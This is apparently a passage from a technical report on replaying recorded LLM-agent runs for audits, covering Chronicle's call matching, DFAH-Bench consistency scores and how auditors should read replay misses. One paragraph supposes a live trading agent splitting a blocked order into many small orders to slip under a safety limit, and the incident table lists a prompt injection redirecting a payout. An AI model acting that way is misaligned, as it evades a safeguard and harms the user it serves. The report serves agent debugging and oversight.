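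Chronicle also raises an error if the program calls a stubbed boundary fewer times than in the original run. An extra call fails at once, but Chronicle can't detect a missing call until the run ends, because the agent might still make it.

### Which changes pass the count check

Chawla and Koul don't describe any check on a call's arguments, so Chronicle apparently compares only names and counts. An auditor can test this on an installed version by changing one argument and rerunning the replay.

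Suppose that the auditor runs the refund agent's model live and stubs its three tools. The table takes one change at a time:

| Change in the replay | What the agent receives | Error? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for "refund time limit" | The stored policy | No |
| Refunds 400 instead of 40 | The confirmation of a refund of 40 | No |
| Looks up order 1042 instead of 1041 | The details of order 1041 | No |
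| Issues the refund before searching the policy | The stored response to each call | No |
| Looks up order 1041 twice | Nothing for the second lookup | Yes |
| Skips the policy search | The other two stored responses | Yes |

In the replay where the agent rewords its search and then refunds 400, the agent still calls each tool once. Chronicle therefore avoids the false miss on the search but produces a false hit on the refund, and raises no error.

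An assertion can catch this, because Chronicle's tests can check which tool the agent called and with which arguments. For example, the auditor could require the refund to be 40. This works only for arguments the auditor thought of in advance. The assertion must also read the amount from the new call, since the stored envelope will always contain 40.

Chawla and Koul acknowledge that reordered calls pass if each name still appears the same number of times. They suggest adding a digest, a hash of the stubbed calls that changes when their order does, but the version they tested doesn't have one. A digest of the names alone would catch a refund issued before the policy search, but not an agent that looks up order 1042 and then 1041 when the original run did the opposite. Each lookup would then receive the other order's details.

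The check also depends on where the developer puts the annotations. Many agents send every tool call through one general function, such as `call_tool(name, arguments)`. If the developer marks only that function, the three calls in the refund example become `call_tool[1]`, `call_tool[2]` and `call_tool[3]`. An agent that issued the refund second would receive the refund policy as the response to its refund call, and the count would still be correct. Marking each tool separately prevents this. If the developer leaves a tool unmarked, Chronicle doesn't intercept its calls, so they run live during the replay.

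### Position compared with content

Matching by content hash would reject both the reworded search and the refund of 400, while Chronicle accepts both. In a blog post signed Tisha, *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, Chawla writes that editing a prompt to test a repair causes a miss under content hashing, and if the replay then calls the live model, the fault may not recur. Matching by position avoids that miss, but the replay still can't test the new prompt, because the stored response was generated from the old one.

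Position also isn't well defined when an agent makes several calls at once. If two lookups start together, either may reach Chronicle first. Chawla and Koul list parallel tool calls among the things Chronicle doesn't capture. Chronicle also can't yet re-raise a recorded exception at a stubbed boundary. If the policy search timed out in the original run and the agent recovered, a replay with that search stubbed won't reproduce the timeout.

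### Cut-point replay and the trade incident

Chronicle's main use is *cut-point replay*, in which chosen calls run live with new code and the rest get recorded responses. A developer can use it to run a repaired tool against the model decision that caused the original damage, without waiting for the model to repeat the mistake.

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, a conference talk with the same title as the blog post, demonstrate this with a stock-trading agent. A user asks it to sell about $1,000 of stock in a company called Acme. At $190 a share, that is about 5 shares. The original run has three steps:

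1. The model plans the trade. It copies the dollar amount into the wrong field and requests `place_order` with a quantity of 1000.
2. The tool sells 1,000 shares for $190,000.
3. A second model call writes the reply to the user.

In the scenario, the broker's server reports success within 30 milliseconds, and no alert goes off. The order is valid, so only someone who knows what the user asked for can tell that it is wrong. A developer who reads the recording backwards from the sale finds the quantity of 1000 in the tool's input and then in the output of the first model call, which shows that the tool did what the model requested.

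The developer can't guarantee that the model will never confuse dollars and shares again, so they repair the tool instead. In the paper's version of the incident, the repaired tool rejects orders above a maximum value. The cut-point test stubs the first model call, so it again requests 1,000 shares. The test then runs the repaired tool and the second model call live, and asserts that the tool blocked the order.

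The first model call receives the same input as before, so its stored response is still valid. A stubbed call that comes after a live one is less reliable, because the live call may have changed its input. Suppose the developer also stubs the second model call to avoid paying for it, which Chronicle allows. The tool now blocks the order, but the stored reply comes from the run in which the sale went through. The assertion about the tool is still valid, but the stored reply doesn't show what the model would tell the user after a blocked order.

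GitNation's *Tisha Chawla*, a speaker page, summarizes the method as replaying everything before the repaired call and running that call and everything after it live "with no model call". In the trade test, running everything after the repaired call live conflicts with making no model call, because a model call comes after the tool. A test with a real model must either make the model call or stub it.

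### Why a live tool needs a sandbox

A live tool has real effects during a replay. Developers usually run a new test on the faulty code first, to confirm that it fails. If the trading agent were connected to a real broker, that first run would sell another 1,000 shares.

Chronicle can't undo a sale, so Chawla and Koul advise pointing a destructive tool at a sandbox, an isolated copy of the service where orders move no real money.

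Like the test copy of a service used with mitmproxy, the sandbox needs the same data as the original. If the test account holds no Acme shares, the sandbox will reject the order for that reason, and a test that checks only whether any shares were sold will pass even if the repair doesn't work. If an Acme share costs $1 in the sandbox, the same order is worth only $1,000, and a correct limit may allow it.

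Redaction can cause a similar mistake. Chronicle removes secrets and changing values before it saves an envelope. Redaction can't cause a miss, because Chronicle doesn't match calls by content, but a live tool may receive a placeholder where the original tool received an account number. A check that allows payments only to approved accounts would reject the placeholder, so the test would pass even if the check would have accepted the wrong account from the original run.

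### Six constructed incidents

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six incidents that they wrote themselves. Each agent calls a simulated model, then a tool, then the model again. The incidents are:

| Incident | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The agent uses the order number as the amount | A fixed maximum |
| Invoice | The agent sends the wrong currency | A currency check |
| Trade | The agent uses a dollar amount as a number of shares | A maximum order value |
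| Email | The agent writes to too many people | A list of allowed recipients |
| Payout | An injected instruction substitutes another account | An account check |
| Deletion | The agent deletes a production file | A check before deletion |

For each incident, they ran the cut-point test on the faulty tool, on the repaired tool and on a version with a harmless edit. They compared it with a baseline test that stubs every boundary and makes the same assertion:

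| Version of the tool | Cut-point test | Every boundary stubbed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Fails in 6 of 6 | Fails in 6 of 6 |
| Repaired | Passes in 6 of 6 | Fails in 6 of 6 |
| Harmless edit | Passes in 6 of 6 | Fails in 6 of 6 |

The cut-point tests gave the expected verdict every time and also passed on 30 unrelated rewordings. The baseline fails on every version because it never runs the tool. It returns the stored result, a sale of 1,000 shares, even if the new code would have blocked the order.

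Chawla and Koul point out that they wrote the incidents, repairs and assertions together, so the scores show that the method works on these cases but don't measure how many faults it would find elsewhere.

The baseline is also weak, since no test can show whether a repair works without running the repaired code. A fairer comparison would be an ordinary unit test, such as the one in the published write-up of the talk. That test uses a few lines of Python, without Chronicle, to pass the recorded quantity of 1000 to the repaired tool and assert that the tool blocks the order. Given the same arguments and assertion, a unit test should give the same results for the tool as Chronicle does. Chronicle saves the developer from copying the arguments by hand and runs the rest of the agent around the tool, but the experiment doesn't measure either benefit.

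### What 192 altered tools revealed

Chawla and Koul also checked whether the tests would detect damage to a repair. They generated *mutants*, copies of the repaired tools with one small change each, such as a different comparison sign or number. A test *kills* a mutant if it gives the mutant a different verdict from the correct repair.

The cut-point tests killed 51 of the 192 mutants, including every mutant that let the recorded unsafe action through. The baseline killed none.

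Of the 141 surviving mutants, 110 could not have been killed by any test built from these recordings. Some changed code that the recorded input never reaches. Others changed the safety check without changing its decision on that input. The remaining 31 mutants still blocked the action but changed a part of the output that the assertion does not check, such as a status label. Excluding the 110, the tests killed 51 of 82 mutants, or 62%.

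An invented check for the trading tool, with a limit of $10,000, shows why so many survive:

```python
if quantity * price > 10000:
    return {"shares_sold": 0, "status": "blocked"}
```

The recorded order is worth $190,000, and the test asserts that the tool sold no shares.

| Change | Recorded order | Does the test notice? |
|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | Goes through | Yes |
| `>` becomes `>=` | Blocked | No |
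| `10000` becomes `10001` | Blocked | No |
| `10000` becomes `0` | Blocked | No |
| `"blocked"` becomes `"stopped"` | Blocked | No |

The change to `>=` matters only for an order worth exactly $10,000, which the recording doesn't contain. A limit of 0 is a more serious fault, because the tool would then refuse every sale, including the 5 shares that the user wanted. The test still passes because its only recording contains an order that the tool should refuse. To catch this fault, the developer needs a second test that checks that a correct order, such as 5 shares for $950, goes through.

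A reader commenting on Tisha's post suggested also testing the repair on slightly varied versions of the recorded prompt, documents and tool responses. For the trading tool, orders just below and just above the limit would be the most useful variations.

### Zero divergences with simulated models

The 20 identical full replays show that Chronicle returned the right envelopes and that the code between the boundaries was repeatable. But the simulated models always give the same response, so the agents would probably have behaved identically even without a recording.

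Full replay would not call a real model either, so a complete recording of a real agent should also replay without variation. It is uncertain whether Chronicle can make such a recording, because the six agents have no loops or retries, which are common in longer runs and make calls harder to number.

The 20 repetitions don't cover the stability of cut-point tests. In those tests the second model call runs live, and these live calls make up 6 of the 12 model calls in the suite. The simulated model always writes the same reply, but a real one might try to get around the refusal. After reading that the tool had blocked an order for 1,000 shares, it could place 20 orders of 50 shares instead. Each would be worth $9,500, below the invented limit of $10,000, and the agent would sell the full $190,000 of stock. An assertion that checked only the first order would still pass. The count check would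 not catch the extra orders, because it covers only stubbed boundaries and the tool is live.

Chawla and Koul used a real language model in only one experiment, which measured delay. They made 50 calls to Qwen3.5 4B, a small open model on a laptop, with recording on and 50 with it off. The calls averaged 3,136 milliseconds with recording and 3,045 without it, and the 95% interval for the difference, from −59 to +241 milliseconds, includes zero. In a separate measurement, recording one call in memory took 23 microseconds. Developers can therefore leave the recorder on with little delay, although saving the envelopes to permanent storage would take extra time. Chawla and Koul didn't replay any of the Qwen calls or test whether the model would make the same tool calls again.

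## DFAH-Bench: how often an unchanged agent departs from its own record

Chronicle's published tests used simulated models, so they can't show how often a real agent would make a call that its recording lacks. DFAH-Bench (Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness) comes closer to measuring this. In July 2026, Khatchadourian gave two commercial models the same 100 cases three times each and changed nothing between runs. The models almost always repeated their decisions, but in most cases at least one of the three runs made different tool calls.

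### The July 2026 experiment

The models were GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and all the cases were synthetic. Half were compliance alerts about a transaction. The agent could check a sanctions list, look up the customer's profile and calculate a risk score, and then had to dismiss the alert, investigate it or escalate it. The other half were data errors, such as a trade with a negative price. The agent could read the error details, consult reference data and earlier fixes, and test or apply a repair. It then chose whether to fix the record automatically, escalate it to a human or quarantine it.

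Both models ran at their medium reasoning setting, for at most eight turns per case. The requests did not specify sampling settings such as temperature, so the providers' defaults applied.

Khatchadourian calls each repetition a replay, but the tools were simulations that computed each response from fixed data and the call's arguments instead of taking it from a recording. They could respond to any call, so a miss was impossible. Identical calls always returned identical results, so any difference between two runs had to start with the model or the provider's servers.

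The experiment therefore resembles a live-model replay up to the first miss. If we treat one run as the recording and another as the replay, a replay system that matches calls correctly would return exactly what the simulated tools returned, until the replay makes a call that isn't in the recording.

In 10 of the 600 runs, the software failed to capture data that the comparison needed. Each was from a different case, and Khatchadourian excluded all three runs of each affected case, leaving 570 runs across 96 cases for Terra and 94 for Sonnet. Only 44 of Sonnet's 50 data cases remained, one fewer than the minimum he had set in advance, so he reports the experiment separately from his main results. Even if every excluded case had matched perfectly, path agreement would have been at most 3 points higher for Terra and 4 for Sonnet, so the exclusions can't explain the low scores below.

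### Two measures of agreement

*Decision agreement* is the share of a case's runs that reach its most common decision. *Path agreement* is the share that follow its most common sequence of tool calls. For one case with N runs:

D = max over y of (1/N) Σᵣ 1[dᵣ = y]

P = max over t of (1/N) Σᵣ 1[tᵣ = t]

Here dᵣ is the decision in run r and tᵣ is its path. 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If all three runs escalate an alert but only two follow the same path, D is 1 and P is 2/3. The software averages the cases within each task and then gives the two tasks equal weight.

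The least detailed version of a path lists only the tool names, in order. The most detailed version adds the arguments, in the standardized JSON described earlier, and a hash of each result. Khatchadourian also compared the results alone, in order. He chose this comparison after the experiment, so it is more exploratory than the others.

| What has to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
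| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, arguments and results in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |
| Results alone, in order | 54.3% | 56.9% |

The results make no difference in the third row, because any two runs that matched in their names and arguments also matched in their results. This is expected from tools that always give the same response to the same call.

Comparing only the decisions would miss most of this variation. When all three runs reached the same decision, the order of tool names still varied in 66.7% of cases for Terra and 68.9% for Sonnet.

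The 95% intervals for the third row run from 47.5% to 55.6% for Terra and from 41.7% to 48.3% for Sonnet. They come from redrawing the cases at random, so they show how much the score depends on the mix of cases. They don't account for how the score might change with three new runs of the same cases, and three runs give only a rough score for any single case. Two tasks are too few to represent the work of financial agents. Khatchadourian has published totals but not the individual runs, which outsiders would need to recompute the scores.

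### Older models and models on the auditor's own machine

Khatchadourian's earlier study of 2,957 runs also found a gap between decisions and paths. On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in every run for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in every run for only 26%. The study can't show whether the arguments matched, because the logs did not save them consistently. Its software also filled in a default decision, without marking it, whenever it couldn't find one in the model's text, which may have made the decisions look more consistent than they were. The logs also listed the temperature of the Claude runs as zero, although the software had never sent that setting to the provider. An auditor who trusted this entry would have expected far more repetition than the provider's default could produce.

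His scores also can't be compared directly with the newer ones. When a score requires every run to agree, adding runs lowers it. If an agent takes one path 90% of the time and a second path otherwise, the chance that all runs match is 73% for three independent runs but only 43% for eight.

Open models on a local machine were much more consistent. In DFAH-Bench, four of them ran eight times per case at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and their agreement on the order of tool names was between 97.9% and 100%. In another test of 50 reconciliation cases, two local models repeated every tool name, argument and result in every eligible case. But each of those cases required the same four lookups, so the agents had little room to vary.

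The local models differ from Terra and Sonnet in size, settings and hardware, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. But it suggests that an auditor who can run the model locally may avoid most of the variation expected from a hosted model.

### The chance that two runs match

An auditor has one recording, and it may not follow the most common path, so the useful quantity is the probability that two runs of the same case match. Khatchadourian doesn't publish that probability, so the ranges below come from simple arithmetic on his averages.

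With three runs, a case scores 1 if all of them match, 2/3 if two match and 1/3 if they are all different. The score can't fall below 1/3, because a run always matches itself. Let p₃, p₂ and p₁ be the shares of cases of these three kinds, weighted in the same way as the published averages. The average agreement A is then

A = p₁/3 + 2p₂/3 + p₃

Replacing p₁ with 1 − p₂ − p₃ gives

p₂ + 2p₃ = 3A − 1

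Three runs make three pairs. All three pairs match if the runs are identical, and one pair matches if exactly two runs are. The probability M that a randomly chosen pair matches is therefore

M = p₂/3 + p₃

For Terra's full paths, 3A − 1 is 3 × 0.515 − 1, or 0.545. The average doesn't show how this total divides between p₂ and p₃, so only a range is possible:

- If no case had three identical paths, p₂ would be 0.545 and M would be 0.545/3, or 18%.
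- If no case had exactly two, p₃ would be 0.545/2 and M would be 27%.

For Sonnet, 3A − 1 is 0.35, and the same steps give 12% to 18%. The other rows follow the same way, with the extra condition that p₂ and p₃ can't add up to more than 1.

| What has to match in a pair of runs | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 90–93% | 88–91% |
| Tool names in order | 39–54% | 34–50% |
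| Names, arguments and results in order | 18–27% | 12–18% |

Two runs of Sonnet reach the same decision about nine times out of ten, but make exactly the same tool calls less than one time in five. The published 45.0% is higher mainly because the lowest possible score on that measure is 33.3%.

ZenML advises stopping if a control replay differs too much from the original run. If an auditor counted any difference in the calls as too much, at least 73% of control replays with Terra and 82% with Sonnet would fail on cases like these, even though the agent was unchanged. The agent would still reach the recorded decision in about nine out of ten replays.

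### Why a different path need not cause a miss

A replay system that matches calls by content compares one call at a time, while path agreement compares whole runs. If the recording is complete and the matcher ignores differences in JSON formatting, a replay with the same path as the recording has no misses. The share of replays with a miss therefore cannot exceed the share with a different path, which is at most 82% for Terra and 88% for Sonnet. It may be much smaller, because a different path can consist entirely of recorded calls.

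Case DQ-030, from the older runs in DFAH-Bench, is an example. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, escalated the case in all three runs, but took a different path each time:

- Run A consulted earlier fixes, then reference data, and called the tool that passes the case to a human.
- Run B consulted reference data and then earlier fixes.
- Run C consulted earlier fixes and then reference data.

Path agreement is 1/3, the lowest possible score. The log contains only the tool names. If the arguments were also the same, each choice of recording would have the following effect:

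| Recording | Misses when the replay follows each of the other runs |
|---|---|
| Run A | None in B, none in C |
| Run B | The call to a human in A, none in C |
| Run C | The call to a human in A, none in B |

The replay takes a different path from the recording in all six combinations, but only two produce a miss. Run A makes the best recording because it contains every call that the other two runs made. But if the replay then follows B or C, the only sign that the agent left out the call to a human is an unused response.

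A call can also be a miss because the system won't use a recorded response twice. In a compliance case, three runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro again reached the same decision by different paths. One repeated the sanctions check, one added a risk score and one did both. If the recording is the run that only added the risk score, a second sanctions check is a miss under VCR.py's default but not if the auditor allows repeats.

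If each recorded response can play only once, the agreement scores also imply a minimum share of replays with a miss. When two runs differ in more than the order of their calls, at least one contains a call that the other lacks, so at least one of the two possible choices of recording leads to a miss. Terra's runs took different paths in 73% of pairs. If none of those pairs differed only in order, at least about 36% of replays would miss on average. For Sonnet, the minimum would be about 41%. Pairs that differ only in order lower these figures, and Khatchadourian doesn't report how many there were.

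Such pairs were uncommon in his older runs. All runs agreed on the decision in 627 cases, and in 122 of those the sequence of tool names varied. Only the order changed in 17 of the 122, the number of calls to the same tools changed in 58, and the set of tools changed in 47. These counts ignore arguments, so some of the 17 cases may also have included a call with new arguments.

Newer models also vary the order of their actions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task on a general assistance benchmark and a customer service benchmark. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied more in the order. The paper uses different formulas to score how often each action occurs and the order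 of actions, so the size of the gap between the two scores has no simple meaning. But the pattern favours matching calls by content, which tolerates a new order, over matching them by position.

### Where runs diverge, and whether new arguments matter

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined where runs begin to differ. It covered 1,140 runs, with six older models each attempting 19 office tasks ten times. One task was to find a free hour in a calendar and book a meeting. As in DFAH-Bench, the tools were simulations that always gave the same response to the same call. In 60% of the pairs of runs that diverged, the first difference came in the first two steps.

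A replay that refuses every unrecorded call would then often stop near the beginning, before the agent reached the step under investigation. But the early divergence is partly due to the short tasks. Even the hard ones took only three tool calls on average, so the first two steps made up most of a run. An agent that takes 50 steps may not diverge as early.

The arguments again varied more than the choice of tools, with an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.87 for the sequences of tool names. These scores are higher than Khatchadourian's partly because Yagubyan gives credit for partial matches. Two runs that share two of three tool names score 0.67 on his measure but count as different under path agreement.

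Yagubyan also checked the runs for correctness. The runs were correct 90.2% of the time where the tool names were most consistent and 61.2% of the time where they were least consistent. The consistency of the arguments was not significantly related to correctness, and he concludes that variation in arguments is "benign".

That conclusion is too broad to rely on when replaying recordings. His correctness test accepted any argument that matched a pattern, such as a meeting title containing the right words. His tools also responded to any request, so a reworded search still returned something useful, whereas a strict replay would reject it. An average over many tasks can't rule out that some changed arguments lead the agent to different information.

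### DQ-003: similar arguments, different evidence

Case DQ-003 in DFAH-Bench contains both kinds of variation. In some lookups, the arguments were similar but the tool returned different evidence. Other arguments differed only in free text. Khatchadourian has not released the recorded calls, so the following ones are invented to show the same pattern, with the tool's response after each arrow:

```
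Recording
  query_reference_data("ACME 2026-06-10")  ->  190
  escalate_to_human("price mismatch")      ->  received

Replay
  query_reference_data("ACME 2026-06-11")  ->  200
  escalate_to_human("wrong price")         ->  received
```

A strict rule matches neither call in the replay. The first miss is correct because the agent asked for the price on 11 June, and the stored price is from the day before. The second is a false miss because a reader would learn the same thing from either message.

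A fuzzy rule could use the similarity score from Python's standard library, described in the section on VCR.py. The two lookups have 14 of their 15 characters in common, so they score 28/30, or 0.93. The two messages share only the word "price" and score 10/25, or 0.40. The table shows what each rule does if it also requires the same tool:

| Matching rule | Lookup | Message | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
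| Identical arguments | Miss | Miss | One false miss |
| Similarity of at least 0.8 | Hit | Miss | One false hit, one false miss |
| Similarity of at least 0.3 | Hit | Hit | One false hit |
| Identical lookup, any wording in the message | Miss | Hit | None |

Both fuzzy rules would give the agent a price of 190 for a day when the price was 200. If the record under review contains the correct price, the agent may then report an error that doesn't exist. The auditor would see a sensible-looking lookup followed by a wrong decision and could easily blame the model.

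The last rule works here because the message tool only passes the text on. It would be unsafe for the refund agent's policy search, even though that query is also free text.

If a tool is simulated or read-only, an auditor can test whether a changed argument matters by sending both versions of the call and comparing the results. DFAH-Bench does something similar for whole runs when it compares only their results. Sonnet's agreement rises from 45.0% for full paths to 56.9% for results, so some of its runs used different calls but received the same information in the same order. With one such run as the recording, a strict matcher would reject calls from another even though the stored responses were correct. Terra's agreement rises only from 51.5% to 54.3%.

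However, different wording for the same request explains only a small part of the differences between runs. By the arithmetic used above for full paths, two Terra runs have a 21% to 31% chance of receiving the same results in the same order, and two Sonnet runs have a 24% to 35% chance. The other differences involve new information, an extra or missing call, or a different order. Some of these may still be trivial, since a tool that repeats the agent's message in its response returns a new result whenever the wording changes.

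### Forty-eight runs with calls removed

An unchanged agent can also miss because the recorder lost a call that the agent made. Khatchadourian tested whether agreement between runs would reveal such a loss. On 6 September 2026, he ran two small local models, Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.1 3B, three times on each of eight arithmetic tasks. Four tasks required the agent to fetch values with three read-only tools. The prompts for the other four contained all the values, but the models called tools anyway.

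This gave 48 runs in 16 groups of three. The models ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed. Within every group, the decisions and full paths matched exactly.

He then made two damaged copies of each run's record, one without the first tool call and one without any tool calls. With the originals, that made 144 records. He checked each record for the names of the tools that the task required, and separately compared it with the log of the *dispatcher*, the part of the program that runs the tool calls.

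| Version of the record | Path agreement | Flagged by the check for required tools | Flagged by comparison with the dispatcher's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| First call removed | 100% | 24 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| All calls removed | 100% | 24 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Path agreement stayed perfect because the same calls were missing from the records of all three runs. If each run of a task consists of the calls a, b and c, and the recorder always drops a, all three records contain b and c. Agreement between runs therefore does not reveal a systematic fault, such as a tool that the developer forgot to connect to the recorder. Random losses would be easier to catch, because if the recorder dropped one of the three calls at random in each run, the three records would match only one time in nine.

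The check for required tools worked only on tasks that needed tools. The other tasks required no calls, so the check missed removals there. The dispatcher's log showed every removal because it listed the calls that had actually run.

Khatchadourian points out that any ordinary comparison of the two logs would have found the same gaps. The dispatcher also runs in the same process as the code that captures the calls, so a fault that affects both could go unnoticed. A log from outside the agent's program, such as the payment service's list of refunds, would be a stronger check. Because he removed the calls on purpose, the test doesn't show how often real recorders lose them.

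The same runs show that perfect agreement doesn't mean a decision is right. On one task, the two amounts differed by 2,000 cents, and the rules required the agent to escalate. Granite's decision in all three runs was to investigate.

### How a lost call turns into a miss

In the refund example, suppose the recorder saved the policy search and the refund but lost the order lookup. An unchanged agent starts its replay with `lookup_order(1041)`, as it did in the original run. The system finds no stored response, reports a miss and, under a strict policy, ends the run at the first step. To an auditor who trusts the recording, the agent seems to have added a step.

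Repeating the control replay helps only a little. A lookup that the recorder lost causes a miss in every replay that repeats the call, while a miss caused by sampling usually appears in some replays and not others. But an agent that has started to look up every order, for example after the provider updated the model, would also miss every time. The auditor needs evidence from the original run to tell a lost lookup from a changed agent. If the recorder also saved the full model requests, the next request after a lost lookup should contain the call and its result.

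A call lost from the recording does not always produce a miss. Suppose the payment's status was "pending" at the first check and "paid" at the second, and the recorder lost the first check. In the replay, the agent's first check matches the remaining one and receives "paid". An agent that was supposed to wait for the payment has no reason to check again, so it finishes one call earlier than in the original run. The system reports no miss because every call in the replay has a recorded response.

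## What the cases share, and what a miss tells an auditor

Whether a changed call shows up as a miss depends first on the replay system. The table gives the defaults of the nine systems described so far.

| System | What it compares | What it does on a miss | Differences that go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCR.py | Method and address | Raises an error if the cassette exists | Tool names, arguments and headers in MCP calls |
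| mitmproxy | Method, address and body | Forwards the request to the real server | Headers, skipped calls, a new order |
| Docker's recorder (model calls) | The model request without its changing identifiers | Does not contact the provider | The fields it normalizes |
| agrepl | A key computed from the request | Cannot forward it, because the program has no network access | The clock, random numbers, local files |
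| ActiveGraph, loading a run | A hash of nearly everything in the request | Sends a model request live | Changes in code that it does not run again |
| Bernstein (model calls) | Model, prompt, provider, temperature, maximum tokens | Aborts the run | Any setting outside those five |
| Kitaru (tool calls) | Nothing, unless the user sets a policy | No miss can occur, because every call goes to the real tool | Any departure from the recording |
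| Chronicle | The function's name and the number of the call | Raises an error | Arguments, and the order of calls to different tools |
| NovaFabric, `mocked` mode | Model requests and redacted MCP calls | Ends the replay | Values that redaction replaced, and tools it does not intercept |

The same behavior can therefore produce different miss counts, so "no misses" means little to a reader who doesn't know the matching rule. In the replay that searches for "refund time limit" and then requests a refund of 400, mitmproxy finds two misses if the client software and request numbers stay the same. VCR.py and Chronicle find none, because both return the recorded confirmation of 40.

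### Why the first divergence is the cleanest evidence

If the system matched every call correctly, the replayed agent has read the same tool responses as the original agent up to the first divergence. That divergence must come from the agent, from the model's servers, or from a condition that changed between the runs, such as the date. After that point, the agent may be responding to something the replay system supplied, such as live data from another day or an invented error, with the effects described in the section on mitmproxy. If the system refused the call and stopped, there is no later behavior to study.

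A replayed agent can diverge from the recording before its first miss. Suppose it looks up order 1041, skips the policy search that the original agent made, and requests a refund of 400. The log contains one miss, the refund, but the runs diverged one step earlier, at the skipped search, and the agent chose the amount without knowing the rules. An auditor who reads only that log will assume that the agent had seen the policy, as the original agent had. The auditor should compare the two sequences of calls before interpreting any miss.

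A false hit can also hide where a divergence began. Suppose the agent looks up order 1041 and a loose matching rule returns the details of order 1042. The agent's input changed at that lookup, so a refund that looks strange later on may be correct for order 1042.

The model's text can change before any tool call does. After the lookup, the agent might write that the customer paid 400 and then request a refund of that amount. The mistaken sentence helps explain the refund, and it doesn't weaken the evidence, because the agent wrote it itself. According to *Package replay* (2026), Docker's session comparison keeps this text with each turn, so an auditor can read what the agent wrote around the divergence.

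### Has the agent changed?

Suppose an auditor changes an agent's prompt, replays one recording and gets a miss. How far this should raise the auditor's confidence that the agent now behaves differently depends on how often the unchanged agent misses. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds, where odds of 1 to 4 are the same as a probability of 20%:

odds after the miss = odds before × P(miss | changed) / P(miss | unchanged)

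The probability of a miss from a changed agent can't be more than 1. If 80% of unchanged replays miss, the fraction is at most 1/0.8, so the miss multiplies the odds by at most 1.25. For an auditor who thought before the replay that a change had a probability of 20%, the limits are:

| Unchanged replays with a miss | Largest factor | Highest probability after one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 83% |
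| 20% | 5 | 56% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 24% |

A miss rate of 80% is possible in practice. The agreement rates in DFAH-Bench allow miss rates of up to 82% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 88% for Claude Sonnet 5, although the true rates could be much lower.

These factors are upper limits. If the changed agent misses in 90% of replays and the unchanged one in 80%, the factor is only 1.125. A change can also reduce misses, for instance when a new prompt prescribes the wording of each search, and a miss is then evidence that the agent has not changed.

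An auditor can learn more from a miss by looking at a narrower event. Reworded searches may be common in control replays while requests for any refund other than 40 are rare. If only 1% of control replays contain such a request, seeing one multiplies the odds by up to 100. The auditor has to choose the event before running the replay, because any miss can look rare if it is described in enough detail.

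Measuring a rare event takes many control replays. If the agent requests no wrong refund in 20 control replays, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). At that rate, the largest possible factor is about 7 (1 / 0.14).

### Can this agent make this call on these inputs?

A single replay in which the agent requests 400 is enough to show that it can, no matter how often the control replays miss.

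The answer holds only if the system served every earlier input correctly. Each stored response must belong to the call that received it, and the agent must not have read an invented error or live data. The instructions, tool descriptions and date must also be the ones the auditor meant to test. Finally, the model must have chosen the call during the replay. In a full replay, the model's text comes from the recording, so a new call shows what the surrounding code can do.

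If an agent makes a request in a single replay, that result is compatible with it making the request in anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of replays (exact 95% interval). If the replay used a new model or prompt, the request also doesn't show that the original version could have made the same call.

### The refund of 400

Suppose the auditor uses the matching rule that accepts any wording in a policy search but requires identical arguments for the other tools. The agent looks up order 1041 and reads that the customer paid 40. It searches for "refund time limit" and receives the stored policy. Then it requests a refund of 400, and the replay system rejects the call.

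The auditor now knows that this agent can request a refund of ten times the payment after reading the correct order and policy. The reworded search doesn't undermine this, since the agent chose the wording and read the same policy text as before. For a payment tool, one such request may be enough to justify a repair. The shop can limit refunds to the amount paid without first measuring how often the agent gets the amount wrong.

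A miss alone doesn't show that a new prompt caused the call. If the unchanged agent requests a refund of 400 in one run out of five, seeing that request multiplies the odds of a change by at most 5, and leaves them the same if the prompt has no effect on refunds. The auditor has to replay both versions repeatedly to find out whether the prompt has an effect.

### When a replay has no misses

A replay without misses doesn't prove that the agent behaved as before, because false hits aren't counted as misses. Suppose a new prompt makes the refund agent request 400 every time. Under Chronicle's rule, which ignores arguments, 20 replays with the old prompt and 20 with the new one would all finish without errors or misses, even though the agent had become much worse.

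A skipped call doesn't cause a miss either. In DFAH-Bench, an older open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, ran case DQ-011 eight times. In seven runs, the agent looked up the error, consulted earlier fixes and reference data, tested a repair and applied it. In the eighth, it stopped after testing the repair, although Khatchadourian's log still records its decision as an automatic fix. If one of the seven were the recording and the arguments matched, a replay that followed the eighth run would have no misses and one unused response.

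An auditor should save the arguments of each replayed call next to those of the recorded call whose response it received. If the arguments differ, the match may be a false hit. The auditor should also list the unused recorded responses at the end of each run.

### Four checks, in order

An auditor who finds a miss can narrow down its cause with four checks. The first two need only the recording, one replay and some logs, while the others need many replays.

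1. Did the recorder lose the call? The service's own log, or the next model request in the recording, may show that the original agent made the same call. NovaFabric also keeps a file, `capture-health.json`, which counts the events that its recorder dropped. A clean count there doesn't settle the matter, because a tool that the developer never connected to the recorder produces no events to drop. The call may also be in the recording without a usable response. When NovaFabric has kept only a fingerprint of a tool's result, it gives the reason `tool_result_not_servable`.

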